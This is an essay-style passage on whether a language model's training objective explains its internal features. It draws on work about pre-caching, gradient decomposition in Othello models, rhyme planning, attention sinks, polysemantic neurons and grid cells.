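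Butlin compares natural selection with learning. Natural selection changes a population, in which traits become more or less common depending on the number of offspring. Learning changes a system, in which dispositions or combinations of weights persist or change depending on feedback. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, but on Shea's account it doesn't have to be perfect, because learning creates functions in its own right.

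In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply this sort of theory to language models. They say a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. They accept that mutations are random and gradient steps are not, but consider the difference irrelevant because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

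This is reasonable for the model as a whole. It is less helpful for the parts, because there can be selection of a feature without selection for it. Goldstein and Levinstein also write that configurations that reduce error are more likely to be retained, which is not quite how training works. Each training step replaces the current configuration, so only the last one is retained. Some aspects of the configuration do persist across steps, such as a direction in the activations that tracks the contents of a square, but a researcher still has to show that such an aspect persisted because of its own effects on the loss. On Shea's account, a feature has a function if it has the right kind of history, but we still need to find out whether a given feature has that history.

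### Proximate and ultimate functions

If the training history determines a model's functions, a model with several training objectives may have several functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish two levels. The *proximate* function of a language model is to predict the next token. Its *ultimate* functions are the broader goals that it has to achieve by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. (Biologists use the same two words for a different distinction, between the mechanism behind a trait and its evolutionary history.)

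Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether anything inside a language model can be about the world rather than only about text. On the theories they favour, a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it, which requires a function it can fail to perform. Next-token prediction sets a standard that concerns only text. They think reinforcement learning from human feedback is a better source of such a function. People rank a model's answers by criteria that usually include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and training pushes the model towards answers that this network scores highly. Because the rankings depend partly on facts about the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements.

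In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) illustrates the difference between the stages with an imaginary case. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard and most still write "Warsaw". A model that has only had pretraining succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", because that is still the most likely next word. A model whose training rewarded true answers makes a mistake if it gives the same answer. Both models may produce the answer through the same internal process, with only their training histories making one of them wrong.

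Williams says that human feedback selects against false answers because they are false. This is too simple, because if the raters believe something false, training rewards the model for repeating it, just as the bank's network would have learned any mistakes its assessors made. But raters often believe things because they are true, so truth still plays a part earlier in the causal chain. "Producing true answers" and "producing answers that raters accept" describe different links in that chain, like "catching flies" and "snapping at small dark things" for the frog. Where the raters are wrong, an answer can fit one description but not the other. This is much less likely when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem.

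Even a model that has only had pretraining could track the world as a means to predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, which is easier to predict for a model with some internal grasp of physics. But a model could also rely on which words occur together, and its internal states would then match the world only because the text does. Williams suggests a way to tell which is happening. "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so the pattern of word use differs from the real pairing of countries and capitals. An experimenter could alter a model's activations to fit one pattern or the other more closely, and see which change improves its performance more.

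Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They used probes to find directions in two models' activations that tracked the latitude and longitude of cities. Pushing the activations away from a city's true position made the models considerably worse at naming its country. Williams is concerned that the researchers didn't test the rival pattern of word use, and that neither model had been trained on human feedback, so the proper measure of success was the probability of the next token and not the true answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models use these directions, but weaker evidence that the directions formed because they match the map.

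Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks it implausible to treat language models as sources of mental meaning, and proposes instead that their output can be meaningful because it belongs to an existing language whose words already have meanings. If so, a model can write a true sentence about Warsaw without any part of the model having the function of representing Warsaw, and we can't infer anything from the sentence's meaning about the history of the features that produced it.

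Butlin draws a different line between kinds of training. In supervised learning, each example comes with the correct output, and the system's output has no influence on the next example. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned in this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. In reinforcement learning, the system's actions affect what it meets next, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible over a whole episode. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action and corrects it by

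reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (current estimate)

where γ is a number slightly below one that discounts later rewards. Suppose an action earns nothing itself but leads to a position where the best next action is worth 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate is 0, the correction is 9, and the system becomes more likely to choose the action.

Butlin concludes that supervised and reinforcement learning both give functions to a system's parts, but that only reinforcement learning gives goals to the whole system, because it alone preserves outputs on the basis of what they lead to later. He means "goal" in a minimal sense that doesn't require having anything in mind. By this standard, a language model that has only been pretrained has no goals, and neither does a system trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner, even if the two behave identically. The copy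 makes a move because the move was in its training data, while the reinforcement learner makes it because it led to reward. A deployed model may likewise have copied a habit from example dialogues or acquired it by being rewarded, so anyone explaining the habit by the model's objective has to choose between these two explanations.

### How the differences affect the objective-first reading

Training differs from natural selection in several ways that make the objective-first reading safer or riskier than its counterpart in biology.

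Two differences between training and natural selection strengthen the objective-first reading. First, somebody wrote the training objective down. A biologist has to infer what helped an extinct animal to reproduce, but anyone who has a model's weights and training data can calculate its loss on any example. This advantage shrinks when the reward comes from a network that imitates human raters, since researchers then have to find out what that network actually rewards. Second, training is more direct. Gradient descent changes the same weights that later compute the answers, whereas natural selection changes genes, which help to build a brain that then does its own learning. This difference also matters when people try to predict from human evolution what AI systems will want.

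The fact that all the weights change at once has more mixed consequences. If g is the slope of the loss for one weight and η is the step size, plain gradient descent changes that weight by −η × g. For small steps, the loss then changes by about

−η × (g₁² + g₂² + …)

with one term for each weight. No term can be positive, so every change to a weight helps, at least on the current batch and to a first approximation. In the first step of the two-input model, the slopes were −2 and −6 and the step size was 0.01. The formula gives a fall in the loss of 0.04 through the first weight and 0.36 through the second. (The actual fall was 0.36 in total, because the step was not very small.) Natural selection has no such precise accounting. An animal reproduces or fails to reproduce with all its traits together, which is how vulnerability to disease could spread among the fast zebras. In gradient descent,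 each weight gets its own correction.

This is probably the best argument for the objective-first reading, but it applies to changes in weights, not to features. A feature usually depends on many weights, and each weight contributes to many features. If a useful feature and a useless one depend on the same weights, the corrections that build the first may also build the second. Reinforcement learning adds another way for useless behavior to spread. When a whole answer receives a single score, the simplest methods make every token in a high-scoring answer more likely, including any pointless phrase. Over many answers, this effect cancels out if the phrase is just as common in low-scoring answers, but if the phrase tends to accompany good reasoning, both become more common.

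Gradient descent can also use improvements too small for natural selection to preserve, provided that other weights change at the same time. For example, a model might multiply its input by two weights in turn, a and b, and be trained to output 1 when the input is 1. If both weights start at 0.01, the output is 0.0001, and doubling a alone lowers the loss by only about 0.0002. In a population of 1,000, chance would largely determine whether a mutation with an advantage that small spread, since the population size times the advantage is only 0.2. Gradient descent increases both weights slightly at every step, and each increase in one weight makes the next change to the other lower the loss more. With a step size of 0.01, the output passes 0.8 after fewer than 300 steps.

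This supports predictions from the objective, because training is less likely to miss a useful feature whose first stages bring almost no benefit. But it makes the history of a single part harder to describe. By the end, the model needs both a and b, and the improvement can't be divided into a share due to each, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share due to its width and a share due to its height.

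Researchers can also save the history of training and run it again, which makes explanations that start from the training objective much easier to test than adaptive explanations in biology. Mayr argued for trying selective explanations first partly because biologists can probably never prove that something happened by chance. That reason is weaker for small models, where repeated training runs can provide positive evidence for chance or for a byproduct, so there is little reason to treat either as a last resort. Repeating the training costs too much for the largest models, so people depend more on arguments from the objective there, even though they are least able to check them.

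Finally, unused structure does little to raise a network's loss, so it need not shrink as an unused organ does. If a group of weights makes no difference to a model's output, the slope of the loss for those weights is zero, and plain gradient descent does not change them. Structure left over from the random starting weights or an earlier stage of training can therefore remain. This weakens the objective-first reading considerably, because a feature's presence in the finished model is not evidence that it was worth keeping.

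Weight decay and limited capacity can both remove a feature that contributes nothing. Many developers use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. If the number is 0.99997, a weight that nothing else affects loses half its size in about 23,000 steps. In a network that is small for its task, training may also overwrite the feature's weights with something more useful. A feature that survives a long run in a small network with strong weight decay has therefore probably been contributing something, or shares its weights with a feature that has. Survival in a large network with little or no decay is much weaker evidence of either.

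## Features that do not help predict the next token

A feature's survival is weak evidence about why it formed, but in a small model researchers can trace the training signal that formed it. Rofin and colleagues did this for features that seem to have no use. They call a feature *NTP-useless* (NTP stands for next-token prediction) at some point in a text if a model could predict the next token equally well without computing it. In Othello, the contents of a square are NTP-useless when flipping the tile there would not change the legal moves, though the same square may matter one move later.

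"Useless" therefore refers only to the very next token, whereas the training loss covers the whole text. If Lᵢ is the loss for the prediction made at position i, training lowers

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

Attention lets later positions use internal states computed at earlier ones, so a feature computed at position 5 can lower the loss at position 40 without improving the prediction at position 5.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

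Words several tokens ahead are often partly predictable from a language model's current activations. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations. One is *pre-caching*, in which the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. The other is *breadcrumbs*, in which the features most useful for the current prediction also happen to be the ones that help later.

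To separate the two, they used *myopic training*, which blocks the part of the gradient that runs from the loss at one position back to the states at earlier positions. Later positions can still read those states, but training no longer adjusts the earlier computation to suit them. If myopic training gives a much higher loss than ordinary training, the ordinarily trained model relied heavily on pre-caching.

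Wu and colleagues first built a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number x and a switch. It has to output x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions when the switch is on. A small two-layer model would struggle to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when the switch comes on. In the hardest version the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, so about nine in ten of these sines were never needed. A model trained in the ordinary way still computed them, and its error was 0.096. Myopic training gave an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

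Ordinary text gave a different result. A model with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions reached only 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier text was therefore available without pre-caching, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

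### Three routes for the training signal

Rofin and colleagues added a third possibility, *circuit sharing*. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so if training builds a circuit because it is useful at position 40, the circuit also runs at position 5, whether or not its output is useful there.

They separate the three contributions by calculating gradients twice. Take the internal state at position i in some layer. For the loss at each position j, first calculate the gradient ∇Lⱼ as usual. Then calculate it again while treating that one state as a fixed list of numbers that the weights cannot change, and call the result ∇Lⱼ*. The difference between the two is the part of the signal that passes through the state. This gives

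direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = sum over later positions j of (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*)

shared = sum over all positions j of ∇Lⱼ*

Losses at earlier positions don't depend on the state at i, so the two gradients are equal for those losses. Adding the three parts cancels the starred terms and leaves the whole gradient ∇L.

A model with a single weight w shows how this works. It receives x1 = 1 at the first position and x2 = 2 at the second, and its internal states are w × x1 and w × x2. Its first prediction ignores the first state. Its second prediction is

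w × x2 + 0.5 × (w × x1)

where the 0.5 stands for how strongly attention draws on the earlier state. The target for the second prediction is 1, the loss is the squared error, and w starts at zero. The slope of the loss for w is then −5. Of this, −1 passes through the first state and counts as pre-caching for that state, −4 passes only through the second state and counts as circuit sharing, and the direct part is zero. Gradient descent raises w, so the first state begins to carry x1, and four fifths of the push came from the need to process x2. If attention ignored the first state altogether, w would still rise, and the first state would carry x1 although nothing ever used it there.

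Pre-caching and circuit sharing have different implications for the objective-first reading. A pre-cached feature serves the training objective later in the text, so it is as much an adaptation as a feature that helps immediately. A feature that appears at a position solely because of circuit sharing is a byproduct at that position, much as larger brains are a byproduct in mice bred for body size. The loss still explains the circuit that computes the feature, but it is the loss at other positions.

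Whether such a byproduct is also a spandrel depends on what one takes as given. The byproduct arises by default because the model reuses the same weights, but training could in principle teach the model to switch the circuit off where it isn't needed.

### Blocking the routes in two toy tasks

Myopic training removes pre-caching. To remove circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues gave the model one set of weights before a chosen position in the sequence and another after it. Later positions can still read the earlier states, and the training signal can still travel back through attention, but a circuit learned for the later positions no longer runs at the earlier ones. In the one-weight model, giving the two positions separate weights would leave the first weight with a slope of −1, from pre-caching. Adding myopic training would reduce that slope to zero, so the first state would never come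 to carry x1.

They tried every combination on two tasks, using two-layer models and ten random seeds. In the first task, Majority, a sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens drawn from whichever had been most frequent. During the random part, knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the next one, yet probes could read it from ordinary models. Probes did worst on models trained with both routes blocked, and restoring either route improved the result.

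The second task, Conditioned Majority, is harder. The later tokens come from those that most often followed the token "A" in the random part. The obvious solution takes two layers of attention, one to mark each token that comes right after an "A" and another to count the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the random tokens. Models with ordinary training predicted the first token of the second half with an accuracy of 0.99 or 1.00, while myopic models reached only 0.76. The mark was a necessary step towards the answer, and without pre-caching the models couldn't learn it.

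### What produced the useless squares

Blocking a route changes the whole course of training, so Rofin and colleagues also developed a way to measure each route's contribution to a normal run. They train a model and fit a probe to the finished network, which gives a direction for the feature. They then train again from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, so that the second run retraces the first. At each step they calculate how far the feature is from its final form:

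mismatch = ½ × (current value − final value)²

They work out how much the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of that step each reduce the mismatch, and add up the results over the whole run. A positive total means that this part of the signal helped to build the feature. (Their optimiser, Adam, averages gradients over recent steps and scales the step for each weight. They keep a separate average for each part and use the same scaling for all three, so the parts still add up to the actual step.)

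For the Othello model, they calculated these totals separately for squares that affected the legal moves and squares that did not. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the totals.

| Part of the training signal | Squares that matter for the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
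| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For the useless squares, direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared parts are both positive. This explains why a probe can read these squares better than chance but less well than the others. Pre-caching contributed, so the model represents these squares partly because the information helps with later moves. But circuit sharing probably contributed more, so the representation is largely a byproduct of circuits that are useful at other points in the game.

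An Othello square may also be useful at move 20 in one game but not in another, and the model uses the same weights for both. Direct training on the first game could therefore improve the square's representation in the second. The improvement would also be a byproduct, but this method would count it as direct influence. The interval for direct influence on useless squares shows no clear sign of such an effect, but it is too wide to rule one out.

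These measurements come from a single training run of a six-layer model. To save computing time, Rofin and colleagues examined only the 16 central squares at every fourth move, and the results varied considerably between stages of the game. The method also tracks only features that a linear probe can find. The signs of the totals are therefore more reliable than their sizes.

### Is there a board inside the model?

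Researchers had been arguing about Othello models for several years before anyone split the gradient. The first study, by Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2023, seemed to show that a model trained only on lists of moves learns an internal representation of the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes recovered the board from the activations, and that when the researchers edited the activations to flip a tile, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Because those probes were nonlinear, they may have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the model. Later work found that a linear probe is enough if it labels each tile as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

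Even a linear probe might score well by using simple facts, such as who last played on a square, without any information about which tiles had since flipped. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates the score a probe could get from such facts alone and treats it as a floor. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, a linear probe scores 0.99, which is 92 per cent of the way from the floor to a perfect score. The model must therefore be tracking most of the flips. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and reported recovering the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. They also found similar board features across the models.

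Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They tested whether a model trained to predict moves uses the board when it learns something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on a small number of labelled games, and tested it on the rest. A model that relied on the board should treat two games alike if they led to the same board, and tell them apart if they led to different ones. On treating games with the same board alike, the move-trained transformer (the usual kind of language model) scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and a transformer with no previous training scored 0.71. On telling games with different boards apart, they scored 0.62 and 0.84 respectively.

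Models were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one.

Rofin and colleagues' measurements explain this pattern well. The direct signal strengthens only what affects the legal moves, so the model represents that part of the board most robustly. The rest depends on the weaker signals from pre-caching and circuit sharing. The high probe scores are compatible with this because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, probing cannot show which of several readable descriptions of the game the model uses. A model can therefore represent nearly the whole board and still rely mainly on the set of legal moves when it learns a new task.

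### Syntax without pre-caching

Rofin and colleagues next trained four-layer models on children's stories that GPT-4 had written in simple language. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the ordinary model typically gave the correct next token about twice the probability that the myopic model did.

They then looked for features that might account for the gap. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations between words worked about equally well on both kinds of model, and direct influence on these features was clearly larger than pre-cached influence. Simple syntax evidently helps predict the next word wherever it occurs, so the models learned it either way. The exception was a feature for how far into the story a passage came. The models received only 64-token passages cut from random places, so they had to infer the position from the content. In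 the two middle layers, pre-caching began to contribute more to this feature than the direct signal did, but only partway through training.

This large gap in loss is hard to reconcile with the results for GPT-2. Wu and colleagues found that the gap grew with model size, yet the story models, which are far smaller than GPT-2, have a gap of 0.76, compared with only 0.12 for GPT-2. The texts and the length of training also differed. Depth may matter too, since a four-layer model has few steps in which to make up for work that earlier positions didn't do. Some of the gap may also come from myopic training being harder, as Rofin and colleagues found it much less stable than ordinary training in Othello. A gap in loss is therefore good evidence that blocking the signal does damage, but only a rough measure of how much pre-caching an ordinary model does.

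### Code features in Gemma 2

Running the training twice is too expensive for a large model, so for Gemma 2, an open model from Google with about two billion weights in the version they used, Rofin and colleagues had to work with the finished network. They took its features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into thousands of directions, few of which are active on any given text. They removed one feature at a time at a single position, measured how much each of the following predictions changed, and calculated

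Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

A high Q means that the feature mostly affects later tokens. Among 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. The feature with the highest Q responds to class and method definitions in computer code, which makes sense because the opening of a definition constrains what a programmer can write many lines later. The feature with the lowest Q also concerns code, in web pages. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes than in the middle. When the researchers strengthened features with a high Q, Gemma 2 produced more code and punctuation than usual. Strengthening features with a low Q had no such effect, so the link between code and pre-caching is better supported than the link between code and a low Q.

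Rofin and colleagues also tested whether pre-caching explains why later words are predictable from current activations. They trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and checked which features it relied on. High-Q features contributed less than low-Q features. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against the idea that look-ahead comes from implicit planning. Another possible explanation is that pre-cached features seldom specify a particular word. For example, a feature indicating that the text is inside a class definition helps with many later predictions but hardly narrows down the fourth token from now.

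Q is much weaker evidence than the Othello totals about how these features developed. The derivation that connects Q to the training signal holds only near the final weights. A feature with a high Q could also be an exaptation, which first formed because it helped predict the next token and acquired other uses later.

### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence that language models plan comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended in "habit" and the words leading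 up to it also changed. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for an unrelated word, such as "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

Gemma 2 behaves differently. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the same size of Gemma 2 that Rofin and colleagues studied. It produced a rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write the word. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. For example, while sorting a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma partly because of a feature for the "1" that it would need eight tokens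 later. Rofin and colleagues' result about look-ahead may not hold for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it comes from a model that improvises this rhyme.

Estimates of how common planning is depend on the test. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, changed the activations at the end of the first line in 23 open models and found that this changed both the rhyme and the words before it, even in models with one billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also required the words before the rhyme to prepare for it. They changed the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, but the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. In the circuits they traced, the model usually retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line only near the end of the second. Altering the end of the first line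 would change the rhyme in such a model even if it had formed no plan in between.

A model can also contain information about a rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, more clearly in larger ones. But when they replaced those activations, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to depend on them.

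Planning also differs from pre-caching. Hanna and Ameisen had models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model they traced has a feature for "accountant" that makes it write "an" rather than "a". This is planning by their definition, because a later word shapes an earlier one. But the feature helps predict the next token, so the direct signal alone could have produced it. The same may be true of rhymes. Human poets often choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so a model that guesses the rhyme early can better predict each word leading up to it. If so, evidence that look-ahead relies on direct features doesn't count against planning, and planning isn't evidence of pre-caching.

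To find out which signal produced the "rabbit" features, researchers would have to split the gradient throughout the training of a model that plans. The stage of training may matter. During pretraining, the next input is always the token from the original text, whatever the model predicted. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" therefore still receives "an" and can continue from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning, in which the model has to continue from its own earlier words, may strengthen it.

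## Features owed to architecture, optimiser, chance or training history

Circuit sharing matches one of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives to direct adaptation, in which selection acts on one trait and changes another as a side effect. Several of their other alternatives also have counterparts in trained networks. Training runs that differ only in their random start can produce different networks, through luck or because several solutions work equally well. Some features depend on how the developers built the network, or on what it learned first. Their example of an animal that lays more eggs without becoming better suited to its surroundings is harder to match, because training involves no reproduction.

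### Attention sinks

In many language models, most attention heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an *attention sink*. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measured it in Meta's Llama 3.1 models in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). In the version with 8 billion weights, 46 per cent of the heads gave the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average, compared with 78 per cent in the version with 405 billion. The first token is often just a marker for the start of the text, with no information about which word comes next.

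The arithmetic of attention suggests a reason. A head gives a score s to every token it can draw on, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights are all positive and add up to one. The head mixes information from the tokens in these proportions and adds the result to the state at the current position. Suppose a head is useful only after an apostrophe, and the text has no apostrophes. If the head gives 100 tokens equal scores, it adds an average of them all, which is mostly noise. But if the first token scores 10 points more than the others, it gets about 99.6 per cent of the weight, and if that token also carries almost no information, the head adds almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined such a head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. It reacts when the previous token is an apostrophe and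 otherwise attends to the start marker.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested whether sinks arise because softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one. They trained small models, with about 60 million parameters, and counted the heads that put at least 0.3 of their attention on the first token. With softmax, 18 per cent of heads did. When they replaced softmax with a function that sets each attention weight separately, so that all of them can be close to zero, the share fell to 0.4 per cent and the loss was 3.70 instead of 3.73. When they kept the new function but made its weights add up to one, sinks returned in 30 per cent of heads. In models with a billion parameters, dropping the requirement cut the share from 45 to 2.5 per cent, and the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

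*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that, for one simple task, the rule that attention weights must add up to one makes sinks unavoidable. The model has to output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer softmax model does this with a small enough error, it must put nearly all its attention on the start marker at almost every position without a trigger. Otherwise some attention would fall on ordinary tokens, and the model could output zero only by erasing information in those tokens that it needs at the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. A model whose attention weights don't have to add up to one can do the task perfectly with no sink.

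Barbero and colleagues argue that because attention sinks are widespread and nobody designed them, sinks "must provide an important mechanism for processing the context". This reading starts from the training objective, but they also tested it. They think sinks limit how much information mixes between tokens. Too much mixing would make the tokens hard to tell apart, a risk that grows with the length of the text. The researchers therefore predicted more sinks in models trained on longer passages. They trained models with about 120 million weights on the same amount of text, cut into passages of different lengths. Sinks hardly formed with passages of 128 tokens and became common with much longer ones, although all the models reached similar losses. In another experiment, they removed the start marker from a model that had always seen it in training. The sinks disappeared and the loss rose from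 2.69 to 7.56.

The prediction about length could easily have failed, so its success is good evidence that sinks do something useful. The jump in loss is weaker evidence, because it shows only that this model had come to depend on its marker. Neither result conflicts with Gu and colleagues' finding that models can predict text about equally well without sinks. Softmax creates the problem of what a head should do when it has nothing to contribute, and a sink lowers the loss by solving it. The sink is therefore more an adaptation to the architecture than a spandrel. Someone who knew only that the objective was to predict text would have no reason to expect a sink.

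The optimiser's settings also affect how many attention sinks a model has. When Gu and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights from zero to 0.5, the share of heads with sinks rose from 15 to 41 per cent, while the loss worsened slightly, from 3.72 to 3.80. The number of sinks in a model is therefore a poor measure of how useful they are.

Later work gave the heads another way to stay silent. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate that multiplies each head's output by a number between zero and one. This cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the models with gates also predicted text better. As *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains, a head with such a gate can contribute nothing without sending its attention to an empty token. (The better predictions are not all due to the missing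 sinks, since Qiu and colleagues found that the gate also lets the layer compute more complicated functions.)

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) concludes that any change that lets a head attend less removes the sink. That seems too general. The same paper reports that a gate shared by all the heads left 30.1 per cent of attention on the first token, and *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes two other gates that left a sink in place. Giving the heads a dummy entry to attend to worked better there, cutting attention on the first token to 0.5 per cent. The open model gpt-oss-20b has such an entry built in, in effect a designed replacement for the sink that gradient descent produces, and it absorbs between 34 and 48 per cent of the attention.

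### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things that have no obvious connection. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a well-known example from 2017, a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Anyone who assumes that each neuron has one function would have to explain this one by inventing a category that includes both animal faces and car bodies.

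The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, is that a network with more features to represent than neurons has to pack several features into the same neurons. Two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can discard the negative values. When the first two occur together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its true strength. Packing therefore works well for features that seldom occur together. On this account, polysemantic neurons exist because sharing lowers the loss.

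Features can also share a neuron by accident of the starting weights. Suppose a network has 100 features and 1,000 neurons, and each feature settles on whichever neuron responded to it most strongly at the start. The features form 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling on the same neuron. About five pairs will therefore share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons remain free. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work from 2024 by Lecomte and colleagues, who demonstrated a mechanism of this kind in simplified models that had room for every feature. The random start placed several features within reach of the same neuron, and noise, or a penalty that favours few active neurons, then kept them there. They also observed this mechanism in trained models.

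A single polysemantic neuron could result from packing or from an accident of the starting weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that even finding many such neurons would not show which explanation is right. To establish packing, researchers have to show that they can recover more features from a layer than it has neurons. They could also look at which features share a neuron. Packing should favour pairs that rarely occur together, while an accident should pair features regardless of how often they occur together. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that a neuron that seems to respond to both rivers and finance may just be detecting the word "bank".

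### Runs that differ only in their random seed

The random seed is the number used to generate a network's starting weights and, usually, the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same objective, so the objective alone can't explain any difference between the resulting networks. For example, the maze agents' preference for one colour channel could change with the seed.

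Differences between runs can be hard to interpret. Saphra describes in The Gradient how her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, which handled unfamiliar examples differently. They suspected that each run had descended into one of several basins, regions of low loss that a run cannot easily leave. But the worse cluster might have contained only slower runs that would have caught up with more training. Checkpoints showed that the models most typical of each cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, so they were trapped, but some others moved to the better cluster.

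Chance may matter less in larger models. Trott describes a 2025 study of models that saw exactly the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Their predictions became very similar early in training, then diverged, then slowly converged again. This second convergence was much clearer in the larger models. Since most research on the origins of features uses small models, it could exaggerate the role of chance in large ones. But models can make similar predictions by different internal means.

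Biderman and colleagues warn that the sparse autoencoders researchers use to find features can themselves produce different features when they start from different random weights. So a feature that appears in one study but not in another may reflect the autoencoder's starting weights. They also complain that researchers who find a circuit in one model usually don't know whether it exists in the same model trained with another seed, let alone in a larger one.

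### The grid-cell dispute

The most thorough test of whether a task explains a feature comes from research on grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex of mammals. As an animal walks around, each cell fires at places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Many researchers think the cells help with *path integration*, in which the animal keeps track of its position by adding up its movements.

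From 2018 onwards, several groups trained artificial networks to do path integration and reported that some units fired in grid-like patterns. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues state in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that networks trained on this task develop hexagonal grid cells if their units cannot have negative activity. These reports also seemed to explain why brains have grid cells. If networks develop them just by learning to navigate, then brains presumably have them because animals need to navigate.

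Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this on more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to estimate its position. The researchers varied the type of network, the optimiser, the seed and the format of the position output. They counted a network as successful if its average error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a lenient threshold. Most networks learned to navigate, but few developed anything like a grid.

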